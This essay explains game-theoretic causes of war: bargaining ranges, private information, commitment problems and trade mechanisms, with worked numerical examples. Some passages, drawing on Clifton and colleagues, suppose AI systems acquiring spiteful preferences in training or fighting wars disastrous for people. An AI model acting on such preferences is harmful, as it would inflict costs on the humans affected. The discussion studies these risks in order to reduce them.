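In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) applied the idea of a bargaining range to states. Two states, A and B, disagree over how to divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. War costs them *c*A and *c*B. For now, assume that both are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble by its average payoff.

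- War is worth *p* − *c*A to A on average, so A prefers any share *x* above *p* − *c*A.
- War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. B gets 1 − *x* from a deal, so it prefers any deal with *x* below *p* + *c*B.

Both states therefore prefer every division between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B to war. This range is *c*A + *c*B wide, which is positive whenever war is costly, however strong either state is.

Fearon illustrates this with two players bargaining over $100. Each can pay $20 to go to war, with a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

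Fearon argued that even if each state expects more benefit than cost from war, this is not enough to explain why they fight, although many scholars had thought it was. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over $100, A would win a war with probability 90%, and fighting would cost each side $10. War is then worth $80 to A and nothing to B, on average. Both would prefer a deal that gives A $85 and B $15, so A's strength explains why it gets most of the money but not why there would be a war.

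Strength may not change the deal. Binmore and colleagues discuss a version of Rubinstein's model in which players can walk away after refusing an offer. This option affects the deal only if it is worth more to a player than what they would get by bargaining. Two equally patient players who could exchange offers quickly would split the $100 about evenly, and the option of a war worth $30 would not change that split. If war were worth $60 to one of them, that player would get about $60.

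### When the range disappears

Fearon's result assumes that the states know there is one true probability that A would win, that they do not prefer taking risks, and that they can divide what they are fighting over. He considers none of these assumptions very restrictive.

If both players in the $100 example are certain they would win, war is worth $80 to each and no split satisfies both. Milder optimism can still leave room for a deal. If each puts its own chance of winning at 65%, each needs at least $45, so they can still agree. At 75% each needs $55, and they can't. In general, the range disappears when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + *c*A + *c*B. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate, so any disagreement between rational states must come from private information. Leaders may also disagree because of wishful thinking or because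 wars are too complex to predict, but then they are not fully rational in his sense.

Because war is a gamble, risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, while love of risk can eliminate it. Suppose a player's payoff is the square of its share, so that half the money is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, and fighting lowers each player's payoff by 0.2. If each has an even chance of winning the whole $100, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, and a player would need a guaranteed share of about $55 to do as well. No split gives both of them that much. But tossing a coin for the $100 would be worth 0.5 to each, so they can still avoid fighting if both will honour the result. Fearon compares leaders who love risk to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

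The range also doesn't help if no available deal falls inside it. If the $100 prize were a single object that the players could neither divide nor trade, the one who went without it would get 0, which is less than the $30 from war. Fearon grants that this could explain a war in principle, but he thinks states can nearly always find a compromise. They can pay each other, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also link several disputes, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid a war.

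Such solutions can still be politically impossible. A dispute over who would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and probably nobody suggested that the two candidates take turns. Fearon concludes that the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics rather than the thing in dispute. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that wars over indivisible things come from the two sides' inability to make binding promises, since whoever lost a lottery for the prize could still fight.

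That left Fearon with two main reasons why rational states fail to reach a deal. Either they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they cannot commit to keeping a deal.

### A longer list of causes

Fearon assumed that players who can reach an efficient equilibrium will do so. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) drop this assumption in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*. They focus on AGIs, AI systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, but their list covers any players who maximise expected utility, meaning their average payoff given their own beliefs. The middle column shows whether the players are in equilibrium.

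| Cause of costly conflict | In equilibrium? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | yes | A country attacks because it wrongly thinks its rival will probably give up |
| Inability to commit | yes | Both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | yes | Two countries fight over a holy site |
| Settling on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | yes | Both players hunt hare in a Stag Hunt |
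| Miscoordination | no | Both drivers in Chicken expect the other to swerve |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | no | A player refuses to cooperate because it expects to suffer for it |

Clifton and colleagues believe the important causes of fighting are private information, inability to commit and miscoordination, and that these three cover everything except a few implausible edge cases. Miscoordination includes clashing demands, where each side has locked itself into terms the other has ruled out.

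They also argue informally that the list of six is complete. Their argument assumes that the players are in equilibrium. If the game has an efficient equilibrium but the players are in an inefficient one, they have settled on a bad equilibrium. If the game has no efficient equilibrium, they rely on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and others about games without private information. Suppose the players can randomise jointly and make conditional commitments, such as "I will cooperate if your commitment makes you cooperate with me". Then any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself is possible in some equilibrium. So if a game has no efficient equilibrium, the players must have private information, be unable to make such commitments, or be unable to randomise jointly.

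If the players are not in equilibrium, at least one is wrong about what the other will do. One possibility is miscoordination, where each plays its part in an efficient equilibrium but not the same one, as when both drivers in a game of Chicken go straight. The other is that at least one player is using a strategy that belongs to no efficient equilibrium. Clifton and colleagues think that a rational player with access to conditional commitments would do this only if it feared that the other side punishes players who offer to cooperate, and they find this implausible.

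*Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, presents its taxonomy of the causes of rational conflict as the first exhaustive one. It also describes a remedy for private information, a device that discloses a player's secrets only if the other player's device would do the same and the other player is committed to cooperate. If players have such devices and can make conditional commitments, an efficient equilibrium always exists. But there may be several, and the players can still aim for different ones.

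### Does the list hold up?

The list is exhaustive partly because some of its categories are very broad. "Settling on a bad equilibrium" covers every remaining case in which the players are in equilibrium, so putting a conflict in this category does little to explain why the players reached that equilibrium.

Clifton and colleagues leave this category out of their main discussion because they think it unlikely, but two results suggest it should be taken more seriously. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev, 2003) treats war as a costly form of bargaining between fully informed states. It assumes that fighting brings the states only costs and that peace is also possible in equilibrium. Even so, there are equilibria in which they fight, although some agreements would be better for them than the settlement they finally reach. The delays that Binmore and colleagues describe are similar. Fearon's two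 mechanisms don't account for either result, but both fit this category in Clifton and colleagues' 2022 list.

The same crash in Chicken can also result from different kinds of failure. If the two drivers crash while playing the mixed equilibrium, they have settled on a bad equilibrium, since the game also has efficient ones. If they crash because each wrongly expects the other to swerve, the failure is miscoordination. The two failures have different remedies, but an observer who sees only the crash can't tell which one occurred.

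Indivisible stakes are a harder case. In a footnote, Clifton and colleagues write that rational players who fight over something indivisible are not in a costly conflict, yet their appendix lists indivisibility as a cause of costly conflict. Both claims can be true only if they rest on different alternatives to war. In the $100 example, a coin toss is worth $50 to each player and war is worth $30. If the players can't hold a binding toss, no available outcome is better for both than war, so war is efficient. It looks wasteful only when compared with the binding toss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the players could reach the better outcome with the moves they already have.

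None of this gives an example of rational conflict with a cause missing from the list. But the list covers only players who maximise expected utility, so biased leaders and AI systems that reason badly could miss a deal for other reasons. It also does not show how common each cause is.

### When fighting is not a loss for those who choose it

Some fights are not puzzling in this way because at least one side wants none of the deals the other would accept. Clifton and colleagues describe two extreme cases. A purely spiteful player wants only to minimize the other's payoff. An unforgiving player would rather punish the other indefinitely than accept any settlement but its favourite. Two unforgiving players with different favourites behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to make one.

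Clifton and colleagues consider such extremes unlikely, but milder versions can still shrink the bargaining range. They call these conflict-prone preferences, which also include love of risk. Suppose a player in the $100 example subtracts half of the other's money from its own payoff. War is now worth 30 − 15 = 15 to this player, so the player needs more than about $43 from a deal to prefer it to war. If both players are this spiteful, the range shrinks from between $30 and $70 to between about $43 and $57. If each subtracts all of the other's money, their interests are completely opposed, and the range disappears because both need more than half.

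AI systems could acquire such preferences in training. If developers select the agents that score best relative to others, an agent can benefit from giving up some of its own points when doing so makes a rival lose more. An AI system that learns from human behaviour could also copy biases that make people quarrel, even biases those people would not endorse on reflection.

Leaders who start a war may not bear its costs, which Fearon considers important but sets aside. If the leader on one side of the $100 example escapes the $20 cost, war is worth $50 to her and $30 to the other side, so they can still agree on a split. If both leaders escape the costs, war is worth $50 to each, and an even split leaves them no better or worse off than fighting. To rule out every deal, a leader has to get something from war that she can't get from a settlement. If victory would bring one leader glory that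 she values at another $100, war is worth 0.5 × 200 − 20 = $80 to her. She and the other side then want at least $110 between them, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

*Political Bias and War*, by Jackson and Morelli, compares a leader's ratio of risk to reward in war with that of the whole country. A leader is biased if the two ratios differ. If neither country's leader is biased and the countries can enforce a peace treaty, some payment from one country to the other can prevent war. If even one leader's bias is strong enough, there are cases in which no payment can prevent war.

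The citizens still lose from such a war, so whether it counts as costly conflict depends on whose payoffs we count. Clifton and colleagues raise the same problem for AGIs, which might fight a war that is terrible for people but only slightly bad by the AGIs' own values.

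## How does private information lead bargainers to fight?

A seller who doesn't know how much a buyer would pay has to guess, and sometimes she asks too much and loses a sale that both wanted. Similarly, a state that doesn't know how much its rival would concede to avoid war can demand too much and end up fighting. Private information is one of Fearon's two main reasons why rational states fight.

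### Risk and return

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 10, so war is worth 40 to A. Only B knows its own cost. War would cost a resolute B 10 and a weak B 40, so it is worth 40 to a resolute B and 10 to a weak B. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

A has two sensible offers. If it offers 40, both types of B accept and A keeps 60. If it offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a resolute B fights and A gets 40. An offer in between would give a weak B more than it needs without satisfying a resolute one.

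Let *w* be the probability that B is weak. Offering 10 is worth 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 50*w* to A, which is more than 60 when *w* is above 0.4.

| Chance that B is weak | Offering 40 is worth | Offering 10 is worth | A's best offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 65 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 60 | 85 | 10 | 10% |

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* calls this a risk-return trade-off. A larger offer makes war less likely but leaves A with less if B accepts. When a resolute B fights, each side gets 40, although both would have preferred a deal with 55 for A and 45 for B. The low offer is still rational because it gives A more on average.

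Uncertainty alone is not enough to cause war here. At *w* = 0.3, A is quite unsure about B but still plays safe. A would also be more careful if war were worse for it. If war were worth 10 to A instead of 40, A would gamble only when *w* was above 0.625.

### Why B can't just tell A

A can't avoid the war by asking B which type it is, because a weak B that A believed to be resolute would get 40 instead of 10. Both types therefore claim to be resolute, and A learns nothing. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, as long as the announcement has no direct effect on B's payoff and A doesn't choose among its demands at random.

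He gives the July crisis of 1914 as an example. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany had its own reasons to hide information. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg did not want to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

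B can show its strength more convincingly with a costly signal, an action that a weak B would not find worth taking. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public promises that would hurt a leader politically at home if broken.

In the one-offer game, a resolute B would give up nothing to signal its resolve, since it gets 40 whether A concedes or they fight. Suppose instead that A forms a view of B's type, and the two then evenly split the gain from avoiding war. If A thinks B is resolute, B gets 50. If A thinks B is weak, B gets 35, which a resolute B would refuse because it gets 40 by fighting. A weak B can therefore gain 15 by passing as resolute, while a resolute B gains only 10 from being recognised.

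A signal with the same price for both types would fail. Any price high enough to deter a weak B, above 15, is more than a resolute B would pay. The signal has to hurt a weak B more, and a risk of war does this. Suppose B can mobilise its troops, which creates a 40% chance of war:

- A resolute B that mobilises gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 on average, which is better than fighting for 40.
- A weak B that mobilises gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34, which is worse than admitting weakness and taking 35.

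Only a resolute B mobilises, so A correctly reads mobilisation as a signal of resolve. But the two sides still fight in 40% of the cases where B is resolute. This is why Fearon warns that costly signals will not generally eliminate the risk of war and may even increase it.

Talk alone can sometimes convey resolve, though. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) shows that a high demand can do this if both sides share the benefits of avoiding conflict and a credible high demand does not guarantee a good outcome. A weak state that could get a decent deal by asking for less then risks losing that deal if it bluffs.

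### Disagreeing about strength

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. But such disagreement isn't necessary for war, since A and B agree on the odds and fight anyway. Disagreement isn't a sufficient explanation either, at least for rational players.

Suppose two states each put their own chance of winning at 75%. Since rational states with the same information would agree, the two must have different information. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational players would have agreed before getting their private information, they can't "agree to disagree": it can't be common knowledge between them that they are rational and hold different estimates of the same event. So once each state learns how confident the other is, at least one should revise its estimate. By sharing what they know, they could reach a common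 estimate and find a deal. Fearon therefore tries to explain what stops them from sharing.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more about how its own army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its army, and Japan's attack plans would have lost much of their value if it had revealed them.

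### Would a better procedure help?

A's single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a crude way to negotiate, and one might hope that a cleverer procedure would avoid the losses. In the case of trade, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that often no procedure can. Their theorem is about one seller with a single object and one possible buyer, under these conditions:

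- Each trader knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other.
- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range, with no gaps.
- The two ranges overlap, so neither trader can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both.
- Both traders are risk-neutral and value money in the same way whether or not they have the object.
- Taking part is voluntary, so each trader must expect not to lose by it, given their own value.
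- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

The proof uses a result called the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure, including ones with many rounds of offers. In place of a complicated negotiation, a mediator could ask both traders for their values, work out what each would have done in that negotiation, and impose the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the mediator, that trader could also have gained by following a different strategy in the original negotiation, so the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has the same results as some procedure in which both traders report honestly to a mediator.

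*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) gives a simple argument that the mediator can't make honesty safe for both traders without losing money. Suppose the object is worth $30 to the seller and $60 to the buyer. The mediator can make honesty safe by charging the buyer the seller's reported value, $30, and paying the seller the buyer's reported value, $60. Each trader's report then affects whether they trade but not their own price, and honest reports lead them to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. But each trader gets the entire $30 gain from trade, so the mediator loses $30.

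Every other honest and efficient procedure gives the traders the same expected gains as this one, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. The mediator could charge fees to recover the loss, but a trader whose value makes a sale unlikely would refuse to pay much. When the ranges overlap, the fees that everyone would accept never cover the loss. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, a seller with a value of $100 and a buyer with a value of $0 expect no gain, so the mediator can't charge any fee. An outsider would have to contribute $16.67 on average, which equals the traders' average total gain from trade.

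The theorem is less general than people sometimes suggest. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the ranges of possible values have gaps. If the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 leads to every worthwhile sale. Efficient trade may also be possible if the two values are correlated. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that it may be possible, too, if the traders value money differently than the theorem assumes. As the number of buyers and sellers grows, the loss quickly shrinks towards zero.

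How ownership is divided at the start also matters. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* describe two people who each own half of an object. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that reported value. If values are spread evenly over a range starting at zero, this rule is efficient and both people are willing to take part. A seller wants to exaggerate her value and a buyer wants to understate his, but here neither person knows in advance whether they will buy or sell.

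### Sealed bids

The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple bargaining procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they don't trade.

Suppose again that both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 25, and a buyer with value *b* bids 2*b*/3 + 8⅓. A seller with a value of $30 asks for $45, and a buyer with a value of $60 bids $48.33, so they trade at about $46.67. If the buyer's value were $50, he would bid only $41.67, and they would miss a deal worth $20 to them together.

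The buyer's rule balances two effects of raising his bid. If the seller follows her rule, her price is equally likely to be anything between $25 and $91.67. When the buyer raises his bid *x* by a dollar, he gains a small chance of an extra sale, on which he makes *b* − *x*. But he also pays 50 cents more on any sale that would have happened anyway, and such a sale is *x* − 25 times as likely as the extra one. The two effects balance when *b* − *x* = (*x* − 25)/2, which gives *x* = 2*b*/3 + 8⅓. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

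Under these rules, the two trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's. They miss about 44% of the sales that would have benefited both, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get about 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, under the conditions of their theorem, no other procedure can do better on average.

The sealed-bid game also has many other equilibria, some much less efficient. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which people captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the rules above predict.

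When the seller asks for $45 and the buyer bids $41.67, each can work out the other's value and see that they could both gain from a trade. The procedure achieves the 84% only if they walk away anyway, because they would bid differently in the first round if they expected a second.

With repeated offers, private information can matter much less. If only the buyer has private information and the seller can keep lowering her price, the buyer has a reason to wait. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes a result known as the Coase conjecture. If offers follow each other quickly enough, the seller starts close to the lowest price she would ever reach, and they agree almost immediately. The result needs further assumptions, for example that both know from the start that a sale would benefit them, or that the buyer does not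 react to past prices.

It may not help A and B, because B can go to war instead of waiting. Wolitzky notes that if buyers have a valuable alternative, those who reject the first price leave at once, so the seller can charge as much as if she had only one chance. A resolute B is in a similar position, because A will never offer it more than the 40 it can get by fighting now.

### How war differs from trade

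A buyer and a seller can't be sure beforehand that a trade would benefit them both, but two sides facing a costly war know that some deal would be better for both than fighting. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* uses Myerson and Satterthwaite's methods to study how much this knowledge helps them avoid war.

If the uncertainty is only about the costs of war, changing the bargaining procedure can help a great deal. In the first example, a resolute B needs 40, a weak B needs 10 and A needs 40. Everyone would accept any fixed division that gives B between 40 and 60, so a procedure that proposes one always avoids war. The proposal doesn't depend on what B says about itself, so B has no reason to lie. A and B fight in the example only because its rules let A gamble on a better deal. Fey and Ramsay add that other researchers have eliminated this risk-return trade-off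 with small changes to the timing of offers.

Uncertainty about strength is worse because it can rule out any settlement that always prevents war. Suppose the two sides are dividing a prize worth 100, war costs each side 10, and B is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A strong B will not accept less than 70. For war never to happen, a weak B must get just as much, since it could otherwise claim to be strong. That leaves A with at most 30. But A has a 50% chance of winning on average, so war is worth 40 to A, and it would rather fight.

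No procedure can guarantee peace in this example as long as either side can refuse the final deal. An outsider could prevent the war by adding 10 to the prize. Higher costs of war could also prevent it. If war cost each side 15, both would accept 65 for B and 35 for A. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that, if the costs of war are low enough, uncertainty about strength leads to some risk of war under every procedure that lets either side refuse the final deal.

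### What if B can prove it?

So far, B could only make claims. Sometimes a player can prove what it says, for instance by letting in inspectors. It can still stay silent, but it can't misrepresent itself.

Under favourable conditions, this is enough to reveal all the information, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose B's army has one of four levels of strength, with level 4 the strongest, and A offers more the stronger it thinks B is. If B is at level 4, it gains by proving it. A then knows that a silent B is at level 3 or below, so B gains at level 3 by proving that it is not at level 1 or 2. The same reasoning applies at level 2, until A takes silence as proof that B is at level 1.

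It can fail in several ways. If A isn't sure that B can prove its strength, B's silence may mean only that it has no proof. If inspections are expensive, some types of bargainer will not bother with them. Proof may also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with a country that has a hidden weak point.

Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 would gain from attacking the weak point but lose more from attacking the other place, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Inspectors would discover both the army's strength and the weak point. If a strong country 2 would gain 10 from proving its strength but lose 15 when country 1 attacked the weak point, it refuses the inspection. Country 1 then makes a low offer if it thinks a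 strong army is unlikely enough, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to make disclosure conditional. Each player hands its decisions to a device that can read the other players' devices. In the example, country 2's device reveals everything only if country 1's device is bound to disclose in return, to offer a deal that fits country 2's strength and to leave the weak point alone. In the equilibrium they construct:

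- If every player uses the agreed device, all the devices disclose their players' information and carry out the agreed actions.
- If one player uses a different device, the others share their information among themselves, hide it from that player and take the actions that hold its payoff down the most.

They prove that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if every type of every player expects at least as much from it as that type could get while the other players punish it in this way. This includes any efficient outcomes that meet the condition. The result doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, who assume that traders can always lie about their values. In their setting, a procedure is too expensive because it has to make honesty profitable, whereas here a device can check the information and withhold cooperation without it.

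The assumptions are strong. Players must be able to prove their private information completely, and they must share the same initial beliefs about how likely each type is. The devices must be readable and binding, and the players may need a source of random numbers they all trust. They still have to settle on the same agreement when many are possible.

In the basic version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects, so two well-meaning players with slightly different devices would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe computer programs that cooperate based on what the other program does. Each program simulates the other to see whether it will disclose and cooperate. Each also cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which keeps the simulations from going on forever but makes the program slightly exploitable. With ε at 1%, a player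 can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by cheating.

In practice, a player would have to show that the program it discloses is the one it actually runs, and reading the program might reveal the secret it is meant to protect. One proposal is to let copies of two AI agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment abilities their theorem needs. They present it as an ideal to work towards.

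### Long wars and determined enemies

Powell accepts that private information matters but thinks it explains some wars badly, partly because they last so long. In the first example, A learns that B is resolute as soon as B fights, and from then on A should be willing to offer 40. Real opponents have more to learn, and they may keep fighting to show how tough they are, but it is hard to believe that this takes many years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. By then, the fighters usually know each other's abilities and determination quite well. Long wars between states are rarer. The 78 wars between states that Powell cites from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and six lasted five years or more.

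His other objection is about enemies who would fight even if they knew everything about each other. In the usual models, a state that knows the least its rival will accept always prefers to concede it, however much that is. The rival gets only what war would have given it, so the conceding state keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. This implies that in 1939 Britain would have given Hitler whatever he wanted if it had known what that was. In fact, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he did not "see any way of accommodating him".

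Powell grants that German uncertainty about Britain fits the events of 1939, since Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia and Hitler may have expected it to do so again over Poland. But he thinks it is much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 this way. He concludes that private information can't be the whole explanation, and looks for the rest in the inability to make binding promises.

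### Can anyone predict which disputes end in war?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts private information as the main rational explanation of war but argues that it limits what anyone can predict. He compares war to poker. If all the cards were face up, the player with the worse hand would fold. Likewise, if a state could tell that its opponent would fight, it would offer more. Its offer already reflects everything it can observe about the opponent, so the outcome depends on what it can't observe. Researchers can identify many pairs of states that are unlikely to fight, but they can't predict which serious crises will end in war unless they know more than the leaders did.

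This is persuasive for individual cases, but Gartzke's further claim that war and peace are equally likely in his model is too strong. He assumes that A's best offer is the one that would just satisfy the average B. In his own example, two states with an even chance of winning $100 bargain over it, and war costs A $20. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, the average B needs $25, but A does better by offering $35, and B goes to war 30% of the time. In the example with two types, the risk of war ranged from 0 to almost 60%, depending on what A believed.

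The theory can therefore predict how often bargaining fails, though not which negotiations will fail. Some evidence from labour disputes supports it. According to Wolitzky, strikes in field studies of union contracts seem to be more frequent and longer when there is more uncertainty about private information. The fit is far from perfect, since real bargainers compromise and split the difference more often than the models predict.

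## Why does the inability to make binding promises cause conflict?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can know everything about each other and still end up with a payoff of 1 each instead of 3, because they can't make a binding agreement to cooperate. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls the game a classic commitment problem, which he says exists whenever every equilibrium of a game is worse for the players than some other outcome.

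States have no court or police force above them to enforce a treaty, so each has to judge whether its rival will still want to keep a deal next year. A shift in the balance of power can change whether the rival wants to keep it.

### A promise that B will want to break

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 100 to divide today and another worth 100 to divide tomorrow. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, and war costs each side 20. A has an 80% chance of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance tomorrow, because B is growing stronger. Both sides know all this.

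War today is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to A and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 to B. Both would prefer a split that gives A 150 and B 50. For example, A could take all 100 today and another 50 tomorrow.

But B could fight for the remaining 100 tomorrow and expect 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, so it will not settle for 50. However sincere B is today, A can count on at most 40 tomorrow, which makes 140 with the 100 it gets today. War today would also give A 140, so A is indifferent and would attack if peace became even slightly worse for it. If B can dictate tomorrow's terms, it will leave A with nothing, because a war tomorrow would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to A. Peace is then worth only 100 to A, so A attacks today.

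A steeper fall in A's strength has the same effect, even if B leaves A as much as it credibly can:

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | B's payoff from war tomorrow | Most that A can get from peace | A's payoff from war today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 150 | 140 | a deal is possible |
| 20% | 60 | 140 | 140 | A is indifferent |
| 10% | 70 | 130 | 140 | A attacks |

B's future strength leaves it worse off. B gets 20 from the war instead of the 50 it could have had from the deal, and it would gladly give up some of that future strength now if it could.

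### How large a shift leads to war?

Powell generalises this example. Let *T* be everything there is to divide, now and later. Let *W*A and *W*B be what A and B can each get by fighting now, and let *W*B′ be what B can get by fighting tomorrow. B will never accept less than *W*B′ tomorrow, so the most it can credibly leave for A is *T* − *W*B′. A attacks if this is less than *W*A. Rearranging gives:

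*W*B′ − *W*B > *T* − (*W*A + *W*B)

The left side is the growth in B's power, measured by what B can get from war. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount both sides together would save by not fighting. War follows when power shifts by more than the surplus before the two sides can bargain again. If the players care less about the future than the present, *W*B′ counts for correspondingly less. In the example, the surplus is 200 − 160 = 40. B's payoff from war rises by 40, from 20 to 60, when A's chance falls to 20%, and by 50, from 20 to 70, when it falls to 10%. Only the second increase exceeds the surplus.

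The shift has to be rapid as well as large. If B grew slowly, it could compensate A a little at a time, and A would never have much to gain by attacking immediately.

The example is a preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still has the advantage. Powell shows that the same condition explains wars that look different.

**First-strike advantages.** Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each side 10, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 70%. Attacking first is worth 60, so each side needs at least 60 to hold back, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Yet if both attack at the same time with even odds, each gets only 40, less than the 50 from an even split. Powell points out that a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Here, that lowers the state's own chance of winning from 70% to 30%. In this example, no split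 can satisfy both sides when that drop, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the combined cost of war.

Some territory, such as the Golan Heights, makes its owner stronger. A state might refuse to concede even a small piece of it for fear of having to make larger concessions later. Fearon found that this fear alone is not enough to cause war. If each slice of territory shifts the balance of power only slightly, the stronger side takes one slice after another and the weaker side always prefers to yield. War can break out when one piece, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes each side's chance of winning. In Fearon's model, any abrupt change is enough to cause war if the states are patient enough, but Powell thinks this result depends on how the model counts the costs of war. If war destroys a fifth of all present and future benefits, the pass has to raise its owner's chance of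 winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

Powell counts indivisible stakes as a commitment problem too, since the loser of a lottery for the prize could still fight. He compares this to a contract dispute, where arbitration saves both firms money only if the loser can't then go to court.

The condition also applies to conflicts within a country. In a model of coups by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, which Powell discusses, the poor hold power and would like to buy off a rich elite with low taxes. During a recession the elite has little to lose from a coup, and one year of low taxes is not enough to prevent it. The poor would have to promise low taxes in later years too. But once the economy recovers, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the poor will raise taxes again. The elite foresees this and takes power during the recession.

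Powell adds a mechanism that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival can cost so much, year after year, that a single war looks cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union had to continue indefinitely, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the moment that suited it best. Both countries could have saved money by disarming, but neither could be sure the other would stay disarmed.

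### Doubts about the explanation

A shift in power larger than the entire surplus from peace is a demanding condition, as Powell admits in his later chapter. States also choose how much to spend on weapons, so a state that sees itself falling behind can often make up part of the difference.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) raises a different objection. If a commitment problem causes a war, the two sides should be unable to make peace unless the fighting somehow removes the problem. Destroying the enemy would remove it, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory for either side.

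Their own model treats war as a series of battles, with an advantage for whoever attacks by surprise. A large and rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war in this model, because a state can deter a surprise attack by threatening to respond with a long and ruinous war. But once attacked, the victim wants peace as soon as possible, so the threat is hard to believe. Each battle uses up resources and leaves less to gain from further attacks. Eventually the remaining threats become credible and the two sides can settle, though by then both may be worse off than if one had handed the other the prize at the start.

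This is a gap in the simple theory, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev fill with another commitment problem. They agree that the inability to make binding promises matters, but they dispute that a shift in power is sufficient for war.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

This is hard to test on real wars, partly because nobody can measure how much leaders care about the future. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested it on people who were paid according to how well they did. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other could accept or reject the proposal. If the other accepted, they might play another round. A rejection led to a costly lottery in which one of them won the entire resource. Both players knew the odds of winning, how these would change, and the chance of another round, which Tingley varied.

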